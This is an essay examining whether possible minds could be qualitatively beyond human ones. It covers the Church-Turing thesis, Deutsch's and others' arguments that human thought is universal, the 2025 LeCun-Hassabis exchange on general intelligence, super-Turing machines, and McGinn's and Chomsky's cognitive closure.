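# Could there be minds of a kind beyond all known forms of algorithmic problem solving?

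## What would count as a new kind of mind

Computer scientists and many philosophers treat intelligence as the ability to solve problems, and solving a problem as carrying out an algorithm, a finite set of exact steps that turns an input into an output. Long division is an algorithm, and so is the procedure a chess program uses to choose a move. If thinking is running algorithms, how different could other minds be? Perhaps people already know the main forms of algorithmic problem solving, in which case later minds might differ from human ones only in being faster, larger or more numerous. Or perhaps most of the possible methods are still undiscovered, and some of them would support minds unlike any yet imagined.

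The usual name for the range of minds that could exist, the "space of possible minds", comes from a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes Earth's animals, any extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that someone might build. Whether this space contains new *kinds* of mind depends a good deal on what "kind" means, and people who argue about this often define it differently.

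### Algorithms and the machines that run them

Logicians in the 1930s spoke of an "effective method", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions. These must produce the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error. A person with only paper and pencil must be able to follow them in principle, and following them must require no insight or ingenuity.

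In 1936 Alan Turing turned this informal idea into an imaginary machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a table of rules. For example, a machine with two rules can add one to a binary number. Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven, and the head starts on the rightmost digit. If the square holds a 1, the machine writes 0 and moves one square left. If the square holds a 0 or is blank, the machine writes 1 and stops. The tape goes from 1011 to 1010, then to 1000, then to 1100, which is twelve. The same rules work for a whole number of any length, and following them requires no understanding of numbers.

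That machine does one job. Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the job of any other. It stores a description of the other machine on its own tape as a list of instructions, which it then follows. Given enough time and memory, it can carry out any algorithm. Almost every modern computer is a physical version of this machine, but with limited memory instead of an unlimited tape.

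The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that whenever an effective method exists for computing something, a Turing machine can compute it. Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim by a different mathematical route, and his definition and Turing's cover exactly the same functions. It remains a thesis because "effective method" is an informal notion, so there is no exact statement to prove. The thesis concerns only what a person could work out by rote, and it leaves open what brains, or physical systems in general, can do.

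The solution space of a problem is the set of all possible algorithms or answers for it, whether or not anyone has found them. In a limited sense, people already have access to the whole space, because every program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs can be listed in order and a universal machine can be set to work through them. But there are roughly 10^301 strings shorter than a thousand bits, and the list doesn't show which of them do anything useful.

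We can be ignorant about such a space in two ways. A known unknown is a question people can state but not answer, while an unknown unknown is a possibility no one has thought of. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the distinction famous at a news briefing in February 2002, and Scientific American's *Rumsfeld's Wisdom* judged his words tongue-twisting but sound. The history of computing has a near-example of an unknown unknown. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wanted an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable. No one had such a method, so the question itself was a known unknown. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems never to have crossed Hilbert's mind that the problem might have no solution, even though he knew that some mathematical problems have none. In 1936 Church and Turing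 each showed that no such method exists.

### Bostrom's three forms

The usual vocabulary for minds greater than human ones comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now, and it does best on work that splits into parallel parts. The kind relevant here is a quality superintelligence, which *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes as a mind that "does what humans can't". *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the book, adds "in practice" and gives Bostrom's analogy of the difference between people and other animals, or between people with and without some particular cognitive ability.

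*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces Bostrom's definition of a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". The definition is of limited help because it relies so heavily on the word "qualitatively". Bostrom also thinks the three forms differ only in what they can do directly. Any of them could eventually build the others, so all three could indirectly achieve the same things. If that is right, a fast enough copy of a human mind could eventually produce a mind of higher quality, and the distinction between degree and kind would be more about how minds achieve things than about what they can ultimately achieve.

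### Four ways to be beyond people

"Qualitatively beyond" has at least four meanings, and a person can accept some and reject others without any inconsistency.

A mind might compute something no Turing machine can. Programs can be numbered using the whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so some real numbers have digits that no program can produce. A device that printed the digits of such a number would be a new kind of thing in the fullest sense. The Church-Turing thesis does not rule out such a device, because it is about what a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure with pencil and paper. But nobody has built one, and neither side's argument in this dispute depends on one.

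A more down-to-earth candidate is a mind that solves, in practice, problems that people with all their tools never could. This is more or less Bostrom's quality superintelligence. The definition has to limit which tools count. If people may use any computer they can build, and they can build a general AI, then whatever the AI solves counts as something people solved. DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, avoids this problem in *are human brains universal* by asking what human civilisation could solve within the lifetime of the universe *without* first developing human-level AI. Clear examples are hard to find. One reader of an earlier post by DragonGod proposed predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Another brought up Foldit, a game in which human players fold proteins, and was told that AI systems do much better. No doubt they do, but that doesn't show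 that people couldn't do as well given a billion years.

A mind that used concepts people cannot grasp would be stranger still. People who call AI "alien" usually mean something milder, for example that its abilities exceed human ones, that its goals could be odd, or that it produces ideas no human community was likely to reach. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that people can still understand all of this, because scientists can read and test even an unlikely hypothesis once someone has written it down. They then raise the stronger possibility that a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) might use internal distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. Researchers might locate one in the model, measure when it is active and alter it to change the model's behaviour, and still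 be unable to say what it stands for.

Whether any trained model contains such things is, as Pierucci and colleagues grant, an empirical question. Their formal argument is that finite descriptions cannot name all the possible properties of an idealised space of internal states. That is true, but it settles less than it seems to. A trained model is itself a finite object, so any distinction it draws has at least one finite description, namely the model's own code and numbers. What might be missing is a description that a person could make sense of. (Philosophers have a name for the general condition of a mind that cannot form the concepts some part of reality requires: cognitive closure.)

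Lastly, a mind might have an unfamiliar profile of strengths and failures. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence strange if it combines superhuman ability at some tasks with errors few people would make, sometimes within a single field. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it familiar to the degree that it resembles human intelligence, either in what it does or in the mechanism by which it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either.

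Their best example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Someone can alter a photograph so slightly that people can't see the change, and the program will confidently mislabel it. A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to features that are really present in the data but invisible to people. So while critics took the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider them a blind spot, comparable to human susceptibility to optical illusions, and poor evidence about the system's overall intelligence. Nor does a high score on an IQ test justify assuming that a machine has the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people.

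### Is there a scale to be beyond on?

The idea of strange intelligence rests on an objection to how intelligence is measured. Kelly (2017) argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on the website The Technium, that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. There is no clear way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but is unintelligent in most other ways. Kelly would replace the single scale with a space of many dimensions, with the human mind in one corner. He expects engineers to invent modes of thought that exist nowhere in biology, much as they invented the propeller and the fixed wing when every flying animal flapped its wings.

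A single scale of intelligence seems natural partly because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Psychologists summarise this tendency in a number called *g*, for general intelligence. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that *g* records a correlation between human abilities and does not show that people's intelligence is general across all domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that any single score covering all possible goals and environments must be arbitrary, since an equally plausible weighting would give a very different ranking.

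Still, this proves less than Kelly wants. Even if there is no overall scale of intelligence, one mind can beat another on every dimension, and such a mind would clearly be smarter. Kelly replies with the engineering maxim that every design is a tradeoff, so no mind will be best at everything. But tradeoffs constrain designs that have equal resources. A human brain runs on fixed and rather small resources, and the maxim doesn't rule out that a mind with a million times as much could exceed it on every dimension.

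### The mapped view and the unexplored-space view

On the mapped view, people already know the main forms of algorithmic problem solving, so later minds can differ only in degree. Its defenders think there was one great step in the history of minds, from creatures that could learn certain things to a creature that can learn anything learnable, and that people have taken it. DragonGod, in *why do people think humans are stupid*, likens this step to the one from a finite state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and no tape, to a Turing machine. A Turing machine can check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, which a finite state machine cannot do however fast it runs, and no one knows how to build a machine that can compute what a Turing machine cannot. Similarly, nobody has named a mental skill that people lack as completely as a honeybee lacks language.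 If a concept is too large for human working memory, people can put it on paper. One can teach a person, but not an ant, to carry out an arbitrary procedure, even though an ant's nervous system may count as a universal computer in some technical sense. The physicist David Deutsch calls beings like people universal explainers, meaning that they can create an explanation of anything explicable. There may also be a ceiling on intelligence. Two players who both play perfect chess cannot differ in the quality of their moves. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) observes that if intelligence in general has such a bound, minds that reach it can differ only in their speed and the information they have.

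On the unexplored-space view, important regions of solution space remain unknown and may support new kinds of mind. This is compatible with Turing's work, because a universal machine can run any algorithm but something has to find the algorithm first. So far, only evolution, humans and, recently, machines built by humans have done the searching. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* describes everyone who has ever lived as one tiny dot in an enormous space of designs, because all humans share the same few brain structures. Bostrom suggests thinking of humanity as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", which holds its position because it got there first, not because it was especially good. The lack of any candidate for the next great step is only weak evidence that there isn't one, since before language existed, no animal could have identified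 it as something it lacked.

Some of the arguments for the unexplored-space view support a more modest conclusion. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a good case that human cognition is nowhere near a hard limit, even in groups and with technology, but the constraints it lists are things like cell count, signalling speed and memory, all of which someone who holds the mapped view can accept. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) equates minds with software and argues that there are infinitely many of them, but they could all be minor variations on one kind, just as there are infinitely many programs that add one to a number.

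Both views can set aside uncomputable tasks, and both can accept minds with strange profiles, which the mapped view treats as unfamiliar mixes of familiar abilities. They disagree about whether some problems are forever out of human reach and whether some concepts are closed to human thought. The mapped view denies both. The unexplored-space view holds that such problems may exist, but it can stay neutral on such concepts, because a method that no one has conceived may be intelligible once found. DragonGod, an advocate of the mapped view, concedes in *are human brains universal* that a mind running many lines of thought at once might handle abstractions that a human brain cannot within any reasonable amount of computation, and that this could amount to a qualitative difference.

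Both sides usually share the premise that intelligence is algorithmic problem solving. Shanahan defines it similarly, as the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments, and treats consciousness as a separate matter. Shanahan suggests that a machine might be aware of its surroundings and feel no emotion, or reach human-level intelligence without being conscious at all. On this premise, a creature with a wholly new form of experience would not count as a new kind of mind if it solved only familiar problems in familiar ways, though many people would consider it the most interesting kind. New values would not be enough either, because a machine could want something no human has ever wanted and still pursue it by well-known methods.

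## The argument that human thought is already universal

One machine can run every algorithm. If thinking is running algorithms, and if a person can imitate that machine, then it seems that people can already think anything that any mind can think. Much of the mapped view's appeal comes from this argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Thinking is a kind of computation.
2. A universal machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.
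3. A person with pencil, paper and computers is a universal machine.
4. So no other mind has a larger repertoire than a person has.

"Repertoire" here means everything a mind can do eventually, however long it takes. The conclusion is therefore compatible with a future machine that is a billion times faster than any person, but not with one that can think in ways people never could, even with unlimited time.

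### Three versions of the argument

The best-known version comes from David Deutsch, who helped to found quantum computing. In the 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If the brain lacks only speed and memory, Deutsch argues, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. (Deutsch quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I.") To claim that the brain lacks something no amount of computing could supply is, for Deutsch, to claim that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Deutsch adds that anyone who accepts a realm that only superhumans can explain might as well have kept the ancient Greek myth that winter is caused by the goddess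 Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld.

In Dwarkesh Patel's January 2022 podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argued that a device could replicate any special organ of thought that aliens or AIs might have and people lack. The organ would have to exchange signals with the rest of the brain, so a device that computed the same signals would do the same job. In principle, a surgeon could fit one to anybody who was missing the organ. Deutsch applies this equally to a supposed organ for mathematical insight and to one for love. On this argument, the only hardware differences that matter are speed and memory, and people can add as much of both as anyone else can.

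DragonGod's version of the argument is that no mind could surpass the human brain in the way a Turing machine surpasses a finite state machine. DragonGod calls one mind more "powerful" than another if it can learn to solve, in a finite time, real-world problems that the other never could. Human civilisation has aircraft, rockets and long-distance communication, which a civilisation of chimpanzees would never develop. DragonGod can't find anything useful that is beyond people in the same way. On this view, a superintelligence might do everything better than people, but it would not do anything that people never could. DragonGod admits to having no rigorous definition of this universality.

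Thane Ruthenis goes further in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on why it may be hard to make AI safe, claiming that a system either is a general intelligence or isn't, "with nothing in-between". There are precedents for such a sharp line. A set of rules for handling data either can express every algorithm or can't, and a few simple requirements for reasoning under uncertainty are enough to single out the laws of probability.

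Ruthenis thinks human thought is already universal because people can model any mathematical object and then compress the model. For example, they can treat a mass of traders as a market, or a long run of chess moves as a strategy. Each new level of abstraction has its own rules, which people can learn even when those rules are unrelated to the ones at the level below. So if everything in the world has a mathematical description, people can understand all of it, using pencil and paper when they run out of memory. Ruthenis adds that any capable mind must be general in the same way. The world is too big for a mind inside it to model in full, and the mind can't know in advance what the next level of abstraction will be like, so it must be able to handle any kind.

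That last step does not seem to follow. A mind only has to cope with the levels it meets, and it could do so with a large but limited stock of concepts. Our ancestors survived for a long time without being ready for quantum mechanics.

### Is thinking computation, and are people universal machines?

Few people in this dispute attack the claim that thinking is computation. William Rapaport argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such proof has won general acceptance. The lack of an accepted proof doesn't show that thinking is computation. If brains turned out to do something that no program can reproduce, Deutsch's claim about replaceable organs would fail, and so would the rest of the argument.

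The more common objection is that brains are finite, while Turing's machine has an unlimited tape. In *A computability argument against superintelligence* (2012), the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann cites Seth Lloyd's estimate that a kilogram of matter in one litre can hold at most about 10^31 bits, so a brain has only finitely many possible states. Wiedermann also warns against the common mistake of inferring that a bacterium has the power of a Turing machine because a Turing machine can model it. By this strict standard, human and chimpanzee brains are both finite state machines, and DragonGod's comparison puts them in the same class.

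A person, unlike a chimpanzee, can write down intermediate results and follow written instructions, so the candidate for a universal machine is the person together with the paper. The paper is finite too, but so is a laptop, and nobody infers that there is a special kind of program that laptops can't run, because one can add more memory. Patel pressed Deutsch on whether memory can be added forever, since the universe may contain only a finite amount of reachable matter. Deutsch answered that cosmologists revise their theories roughly every ten years, and that a limit set by the universe would differ from one built into human brains. A limit set by the universe would presumably apply to every other mind as well, so it could not make one mind's repertoire larger than another's. I therefore don't think the brain's finiteness weakens the argument much, as long as the conclusion is only about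 what people could do eventually.

### Running a program and understanding it

If an AI performs 10^15 operations a second, a person working through its program by hand, at one operation a second, would need about 30 million years to reproduce one second of its thought. At the end, the person would have no idea what the AI had been thinking about. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining someone in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language.

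Perhaps the person and the paper together understand something that the person alone does not. But that would not let the person share the AI's thoughts. An ant colony trained to push the right pebbles around could carry out the same program without any ant understanding it.

Deutsch distinguishes the brain's ability to run any program from the ability to create explanations. A universal explainer needs both, and he treats the second as a matter of software. His argument therefore depends heavily on the charge of supernaturalism. Turing's work covers the case where people lack speed and memory. To rule out that they lack something else, Deutsch relies on a view about what makes an explanation good. When Patel asked what could falsify the claim that every interesting problem is soluble, Deutsch said that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. His argument for it is that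 each particular claim of insolubility is a bad explanation. People who say that something is forever beyond us need to explain why, because otherwise they could say the same about anything.

This is a good reason not to declare consciousness, for example, permanently mysterious, but a weaker reason to think that nothing is permanently mysterious. Rees's claim was about what is inexplicable to people, not what is inexplicable altogether. The Persephone myth is a bad explanation because its details could be changed at will and it would account for winter just as well. A superhuman theory might not have this flaw. It could be precise, make predictions that people could check, and lead to working machines, and people might still be unable to understand it.

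### Who writes the programs?

Unlike a computer, which people program, an explainer has to invent its own programs. Surprisingly simple systems can also run every program. Rule 110 is universal, though it is only a row of black and white cells, each of which changes colour according to its own colour and its two neighbours'. DragonGod accepts that an ant's brain is probably universal too, but replies that ants lack universal *learning*, which belongs to the software. That seems right, but Turing's results then no longer support the argument, because they concern what a machine can do once it has the program.

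No program can learn to predict every computable sequence, and for each program there is another that learns a sequence it can't. Given any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit, we can build a sequence by running the program and always writing down the opposite of its prediction. This sequence is computable, because a program produces it, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. A second program, which runs the predictor and reverses its answers, gets every digit right. If thinking is computation, the same limit applies to people. The sequence is highly contrived, though, and DragonGod claims only that people can learn any "natural" real-world problem. That may well be true, but it depends on which problems the world contains, which the mathematics of universal machines can't settle.

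A commenter on Ruthenis's essay argues that the threshold for generality may be so low that many animals, or the neural networks of 1995, had already crossed it. The hard part would then be finding good programs, and people would be ahead because language and culture let them accumulate what they find. Ruthenis replies that generality requires a planner that can immediately use any concept the mind has just formed. In Ruthenis's example, a person who has forgotten noughts and crosses hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. The person will win easily, having worked out in advance that the centre square is valuable, whereas an animal has to eat a new fruit to learn whether it is good. The commenter answers that nobody can tell an animal the rules of anything, so the example may show only what language does.

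Ruthenis also proposes an observational test. If people were not fully general, they should sometimes see an octopus do a series of things that reliably benefits it, and never be able to work out why it succeeds. This doesn't seem to happen. The commenter points out that animals were baffling until people had spent centuries studying them. Both could be right, and the test is still evidence that no animal on Earth thinks in ways people can't understand. It is much weaker evidence about minds that don't exist yet, because nobody has been able to observe them.

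### Which people are universal?

If universality is all or nothing, there should be a fact about who has it. One reader asked DragonGod whether a person with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90 is a universal learner, and then at what IQ universality begins. DragonGod holds that a broken laptop doesn't prove that laptops aren't universal, and that most people could learn linear algebra, for example, if they started early enough and had enough time.

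Patel put the same problem to Deutsch using an American survey of adult literacy, in which between 21 and 24% of those surveyed were in the lowest group. People in this group could not, for example, find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that brain damage can make some tasks impossible, but that for a group this large the cause must be software. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Deutsch's own relatives had not wanted to learn new languages either, but they learned them quickly when they had to emigrate. Patel thought it simpler to suppose that some people are less able, and cited identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that adults might be responding to some trait the twins share that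 no one has thought to measure.

That reply is hard to refute, which is part of its weakness. But Deutsch's concession about apes is more revealing. When asked about the limits of hardware, he guessed that someone could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by rewiring its neurons, without adding any memory. If so, an ape's brain is adequate hardware, and apes differ from people only in software. The argument about hardware then doesn't rule out a further difference of the same sort between people and something else. To rule it out, one has to show that no program could surpass the human one in the way the human one surpasses the ape's.

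### The price of a bad method

A room has 100 switches and 100 lamps, and each switch flips its own set of lamps. The goal is to turn every lamp off. The order of presses doesn't matter, and pressing a switch twice undoes it, so there are 2^100 combinations to try. A computer that checks a billion of them every second would need about 4 × 10^13 years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. But the puzzle is a set of 100 simultaneous equations, and the school method of eliminating one unknown at a time solves it in roughly n^3 steps for n switches. For 100 switches, that is a million steps, which take a millisecond at a billion steps a second.

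Anyone can carry out either method. If all that counts is what a mind can do eventually, a civilisation that knows only trial and error can solve the same problems as one that knows elimination. Faster hardware would hardly help the first civilisation. A computer a million times as fast would still take 40 million years, and adding 20 switches to the room would cancel the improvement.

Deutsch allows that people could not solve some travelling-salesman problems (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) in the age of the universe, and counts this as a limit of speed. Whether those problems have a shortcut depends on the question known as P versus NP. But in the room with the lamps, the first civilisation lacks an idea, and it would be odd to call that a lack of speed. Deutsch would no doubt say that people can have the idea, or can copy it from whoever has it first. They can certainly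 copy it, but the two views disagree about whether they would ever have come up with it themselves.

DragonGod, who counts only what civilisation could solve within the lifetime of the universe, does address this question. If people spent millennia on a problem and found nothing better than random search, DragonGod thinks a superintelligence would probably have to search at random too. The mapped view needs this claim, and it could be true. But it is a conjecture about algorithms that nobody has found, and universality doesn't show how likely it is.

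*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) uses a much stricter standard. An agent is general only if it can learn whatever any other agent can learn, and a task counts as impossible for people if learning it would take a person more than 120 years, a generous human lifetime, while a computer needs seconds. Examples include telling a person's age and smoking habits from an image of the retina, and recovering a password from the sound of typing. People are clearly not general by this standard. But the standard applies to people without computers, and it doesn't distinguish tasks that need an unknown idea from tasks that just take a long time.

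### LeCun, Hassabis and Musk

In December 2025 some of the best-known people in AI had the same disagreement in public. It began with The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview with Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as an AI researcher at Meta. LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people only imagine it is general. He gave the example of chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because they can't explore the tree of possible moves fast enough or remember enough of it.

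Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but wrote that a general system could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. On chess, he found it amazing that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all. Elon Musk agreed, saying "Demis is right," according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

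LeCun and colleagues answered at greater length in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that people are general in either of Hassabis's senses. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and think it would make little difference if they were. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they don't notice the problems they can't handle. As examples of human limits, they say that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people are bad at finding their way by echoes, as bats do. They would replace general intelligence as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to beat people at anything important that they do and also do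 what they can't.

Humans' poor chess play and lack of a bat's hearing are weak evidence against the universality argument. LeCun himself attributes the poor chess play to limited speed and memory, and the argument allows minds to differ in both. People have also built sonar, which lets them use echoes without a bat's hearing.

LeCun gave a more interesting example in a 2019 interview, which Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. LeCun is sure that the child's visual cortex would never learn to see as well as an ordinary one. That's plausible, but as an adult with a computer, the same person could get around the specialisation of their visual cortex. They could record the signals, notice which fibres tend to be active together, and work out from this which ones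 carry neighbouring points of the image.

In the same interview LeCun counted the ways of sorting the signals from one eye into two classes. If each of the million nerve fibres is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) possible ways to sort them. Neither a brain nor anything else could carry out more than a tiny fraction of these. Nearly all of them have no description much shorter than a complete table of answers, and a table with 2^1,000,000 entries would not fit in the observable universe. Relative to the set of all functions, people are extremely specialised, but so is every other mind that could physically exist.

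Hassabis also overreaches when he moves from what a Turing machine can *compute* to what a system can *learn*. The predictor that gets every digit wrong is a counterexample to the claim as he states it. The remaining claim is that people with computers could run any algorithm that another mind runs, though they may be far from knowing the good ones. LeCun and Hassabis could probably both agree to this, and it is consistent with either the mapped view or the unexplored-space view.

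### Machines stronger than Turing's

All of this depends on Turing's machine being the most powerful kind, but mathematicians have described stronger machines since the 1930s. They start from the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No ordinary program can solve it. To see why, suppose a program H always gave the correct answer. Then one could write a program D that takes the code of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own code, and does the opposite. When D is run on its own code, it runs forever if H's answer is that it will stop, and it stops if H's answer is that it will run forever. Either way H is wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

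In 1939 Turing imagined giving a machine an "oracle", a box that supplies the answers to some problem of this kind. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can solve a problem that no ordinary computer can. But the same proof shows that no such machine can decide which machines *with that oracle* will stop. Deciding that takes a stronger oracle, and machines with the stronger oracle have a harder halting problem of their own, and so on without end. In mathematics, then, there is always another step up like the one from a finite state machine to a Turing machine. DragonGod's claim holds only if nobody can build a machine more powerful than a Turing machine. Eric Steinhart's *Supermachines and Superminds* extends the series to minds, from bacteria through humans to machines with infinitely many internal states.

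Wiedermann has tried to connect such machines with real thinking. He first argued in *Can Cognitive and Intelligent Systems Outperform Turing Machines?* that cognitive systems might in principle outperform Turing machines, and in *On Super-Turing Computing Power and Hierarchies of Artificial General Intelligence Systems* (2010) that AI systems form an infinite hierarchy, each able to solve strictly more problems than the ones below it. The 2012 paper extends this to cognitive systems in general. Unlike a standard Turing machine, which receives its input, computes and stops, an animal or a society keeps interacting with its surroundings, and its design changes over the generations in ways that perhaps no algorithm can describe.

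Wiedermann models this as an endless series of finite machines, each of which keeps some of the internal states of the one before. He and Jan van Leeuwen proved that such a series is equivalent to a Turing machine that receives "advice", meaning extra information that may depend on how much input the machine has read but not on what the input was. Advice can let the machine solve problems that no ordinary Turing machine can, such as whether a given program ever stops. For programs of a given length, the advice could be the one that runs longest before stopping. The machine runs it side by side with the program being tested, and if the longest-running program finishes first, the other will never stop. The hierarchy arises because machines that get more advice can solve more problems. According to Wiedermann, some of its levels correspond roughly to human intelligence, and infinitely many are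 higher.

Wiedermann concludes, as the 2012 title suggests, that artificial minds will solve the same kinds of problem as natural ones, only faster and more reliably, even though this result seems to support the unexplored-space view. The proof shows that the right advice exists but gives no way to obtain it. Someone who tossed a coin forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no program can print, but that sequence would be of no use for solving the halting problem. More computing power would not help either, because the running times involved grow faster than any computable function. Some Turing machines with only six internal states and two symbols run for more than 10^2879 steps before they stop.

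Physics may not permit any of these machines. Deutsch argued in 1985 that a quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps very slowly. If Deutsch is right, no finite device can serve as an oracle. The only possibility Wiedermann considers promising in theory involves black holes. In some solutions to Einstein's equations, a computer could run forever while an observer who falls into a rotating black hole receives all its signals within a finite time. The observer would learn whether the computer had ever stopped. But the computer would need unlimited energy and memory, and nobody knows whether real black holes behave like the idealised ones.

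Deutsch told Patel that even an uncomputable function in the laws of physics would not put the world beyond human understanding. Physicists would call it f(x) and study its properties, but would be unable to calculate some of its values. Even if he is right, a mind that *could* calculate them would have a larger repertoire than any person with any number of computers. People might also have trouble recognising such a mind. An ordinary program with a long enough table could produce any finite list of correct answers, and if an oracle reports that a program will never stop, people can't confirm it by waiting.

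## Whether some ideas are closed to human minds

Physicists can write f(x) for a function they can't calculate because they already have the idea of a function. A creature without that idea could not name what it was missing. Rats are probably in this position with prime numbers, and some philosophers think people must be in it with something else. If so, a person with pencil, paper and computers might be able to run every program and still be unable to think some of the thoughts that other minds have.

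### McGinn and Chomsky

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property or understand that theory. Closure is therefore relative to a type of mind, and what is closed to a rat may be open to a monkey. A property can be real even if a type of mind is closed to it, as monkeys presumably are to the property of being an electron.

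A mind that cannot grasp an explanation may still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a mind of the sort David Hume thought people had, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a mind might see salt dissolve and be puzzled, but it could never explain why this happens, because it could not form the idea of an atom. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain must produce it, but looking inward reveals only experiences and not how they depend on the brain. A full theory would also have to explain the experiences of bats, so anyone who understood it would know what it is like to find one's way by echoes. McGinn doubts that a person could ever know that.

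The linguist Noam Chomsky had drawn a similar line in the mid-1970s between problems, which fall within human cognitive capacities, and mysteries, which do not. In the second of his Dewey Lectures, Chomsky (2014) borrows from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce the idea that the human mind comes with a limited range of "admissible hypotheses". Peirce thought the range had to be narrow for people ever to hit on correct theories. But a narrow range also puts other theories out of reach, and perhaps some questions too, including ones that "some different mind might recognize to be the right ones to ask".

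In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, Chomsky says that a rat can learn quite complicated mazes, but never one that requires it to turn right at every prime number, because it lacks the concept and can't be taught it. He sees no reason for people to be free of such limits, unless they are angels. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) calls the view that human understanding has limits a truism. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and whatever gives a mind its abilities should also limit them. Chomsky adds that what counts as a mystery depends on the species, since ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments.

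It may well be a truism that human minds have limits. Most of the dispute is about the further claim that some truths lie beyond those limits, which is not a truism.

### Wolpert's paramecium

People often ask the question McGinn uses as his example. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute considers things that nobody could ask about. He points out that a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, can't answer or understand human questions about the physical world, or even conceive of a question. He asks whether there might be other mental tools, as basic as question and answer and just as necessary for understanding the world, that people will never be able to imagine.

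Wolpert distinguishes ideas that humans cannot conceive of from more familiar kinds of ignorance. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can conceive of the number. Mathematicians have proved that no proof or program can settle certain questions, but they can state exactly what those questions are.

His reasons for suspecting that such tools exist are partly biological. Gram for gram, the brain uses more energy than almost any other organ. Natural selection should therefore have given our ancestors roughly the least intelligence that would do for life on the savanna. If a complete physics requires some ability that is useless to a hunter-gatherer, people probably don't have it. (Wolpert also has a statistical argument, from the failure of every other species to understand physics.)

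Hunter-gatherers had no use for relativity, yet humans later came to understand it. Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, imagines extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. They would have found apes that had no writing or mathematics, could not see bacteria, and had brains built for medium-sized objects and flat space. They would have reported that these apes could not understand most of the cosmos. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

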